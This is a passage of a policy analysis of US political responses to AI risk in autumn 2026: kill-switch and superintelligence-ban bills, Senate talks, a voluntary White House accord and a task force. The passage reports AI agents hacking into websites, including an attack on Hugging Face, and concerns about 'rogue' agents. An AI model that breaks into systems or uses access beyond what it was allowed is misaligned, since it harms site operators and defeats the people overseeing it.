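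Also on 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to get the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have let the government shut down an AI system that looked dangerous. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so (Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). That week Hinton told CNN that a kill switch wouldn't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He may well be right, but his remark gave senators little reason to fight for Kennedy's bill.

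A week later Sanders and Casar published the details of their own bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The bill came out the same day Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, and two days after 20 countries called for tighter control of frontier AI.

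### The Senate talks

Thune was writing a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources saw it as the only viable option before 2027. Advocacy groups had access to the unpublished draft and were commenting on it, as were frontier developers.

Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported the talks more strongly than anyone else. The talks had nonetheless stalled by 29 September without producing a bill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the arrival of the new Congress. Part of the problem may have been that the senators saw the bill's scope differently. Cruz said it was about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while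 Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for the risks of AI systems in general.

House leaders were even less interested. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres.

Altman declined to attend Hawley's hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. He could miss it because his company had other ways to reach the same lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The scientists' best-known meeting with senators that month lasted about an hour.

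Three outside experts testified that day. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wanted evaluators to work inside companies while those companies develop and use new models. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage even if it was careful. Hawley had announced a liability bill the day before, but it covers only reckless design and reckless use. Ohm was therefore asking him to go further with an idea he already had.

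### The accord of 29 September

The accord began with a closed lunch at the White House. Trump sat between Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, and afterwards took questions on the driveway with the executives standing behind him. Johnson was there too. Published accounts of the lunch and the signing mention no outside scientist among the guests.

The companies accepted internal controls and outside audits and promised to make sure their AI doesn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it can't be legally enforced, though the text says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

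Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". He had wanted a slowdown, but Trump had promised that same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its own progress, and the company had halted the release of a new model the day before. The accord didn't require OpenAI to do either.

The academics who spoke to the Associated Press were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

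Building frontier models helped the executives get invited, though it wasn't their only advantage. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had together given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. The seat-at-the-table argument correctly predicts who was invited, but it is less accurate about the results, because Amodei and OpenAI had both asked for more than they got.

### The Super Intelligence Force

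Trump had also talked about having a board of about ten people oversee the companies. On 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other members named in the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

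Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not mention scientists or universities. Campaigners could be consulted as public interest groups, and Clayton could still choose to consult academics. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had helped revive the testing order in June.

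### After the elections

The elections of 3 November had not broken the deadlock when a new alarm arose later that month. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

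Four senators soon called for action again. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year, and Sanders wanted an immediate pause (Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked for "independent examiners in these companies". Amodei, an executive, had proposed something similar in September, and Hobbhahn, an outside expert, had recommended something similar at Hawley's hearing, so either could claim some credit for Kelly's request.

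The table summarises what each group had achieved by then.

| Group | Access | Uptake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Closed briefing; three witnesses at Hawley's hearing | A ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, similar to one that scientists had called for | No law |
| Departing insiders | Kokotajlo at Hawley's hearing; Coxon reached members through X | Members repeated Coxon's warning, but no official text clearly draws on it | No law |
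| Executives | White House lunch; OpenAI's dozens of meetings with members | The accord includes practices that some companies already followed | A voluntary accord, but no compulsory rules or slowdown |

The executives did best on all three measures, but none of the groups got Congress to pass a law.

### Insiders, scientists or the incident

One explanation is that politicians responded to insiders rather than to scientists. The timing supports this, because Congress was quiet on 4 September and in uproar a week later. The recess doesn't explain the earlier quiet, since members were still away from Washington when Coxon posted. The November alarm also began with company staff, and Mills reports no new break-in that might have caused it. But two of the four senators who spoke up in November, Sanders and Van Hollen, had already done so in September.

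This explanation doesn't fit the earlier warnings well. More than a thousand employees signed Pacing the Frontier in July, and Congress did much less in response. Coxon may have had more effect because he was blunter and had given up money, or because he posted just after the news about the German website. He can't have inspired Sanders's ban, which Sanders had announced before Coxon resigned, or Thune's bill, which dates from July at the latest. He probably made more members of Congress feel they had to say something about AI, but Johnson and Trump, who could stop any bill, didn't change their positions.

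Another possibility is that scientists' earlier efforts made the bill more likely. Hinton and Sanders had discussed AI together at Georgetown University in November 2025 (Combs (2025), in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). In April, Sanders hosted Tegmark and three other researchers at the Capitol and dismissed criticism from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Sanders's version is stricter, because the institute would have allowed development once scientists agreed it was safe. The institute's statement could plausibly have led to the bill, though the evidence is mostly that they resemble each other.

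Preparation also helps explain why members of Congress had proposals ready. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill a year earlier, and Stuart Russell had suggested a kill switch to the Senate in 2023. But scientists had been warning Congress for more than three years, so their preparation can't explain why the alarm came in September. It also explains little about the Republicans' response. Hawley talked about AI agents crashing a hospital or shutting down a bank, which are much smaller harms than extinction. Even Sanders, when he promoted his ban, relied on company leaders' admissions that they didn't fully understand their technology.

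The attack on Hugging Face might have been enough to prompt the government's response without either group. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that incidents of agents hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, as Solender reported. Hawley based his investigation on the attack, and the promise about hacking in the White House accord is hard to explain without it. In late September the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The break-ins explain these decisions better than anything Coxon or Hinton said.

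However, seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the uproar in Congress. The attack also did not determine what politicians asked for, since Sanders wanted a ban, Kennedy an off switch, Hawley liability and Trump a voluntary accord. The incidents are hard to separate from the scientists' work, because outside researchers discovered the German incident and Cotra's team helped explain why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

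The most plausible account combines all three. Scientists and campaigners had supplied some of the proposals, the attacks made the danger concrete, and Coxon made it awkward for members to stay silent. But the order of events doesn't prove this. Coxon's post preceded the calls for action, but it also came eight weeks before an election, so members may have been responding to voters more than to any expert. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

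The drafts of the bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would be better evidence, if the senators released them. If the July draft already contained the safeguards under discussion in late September, Coxon's resignation and Hinton's briefing added little to the text. If the senators added safeguards after 8 September, their aides could say whose comments they had at the time.
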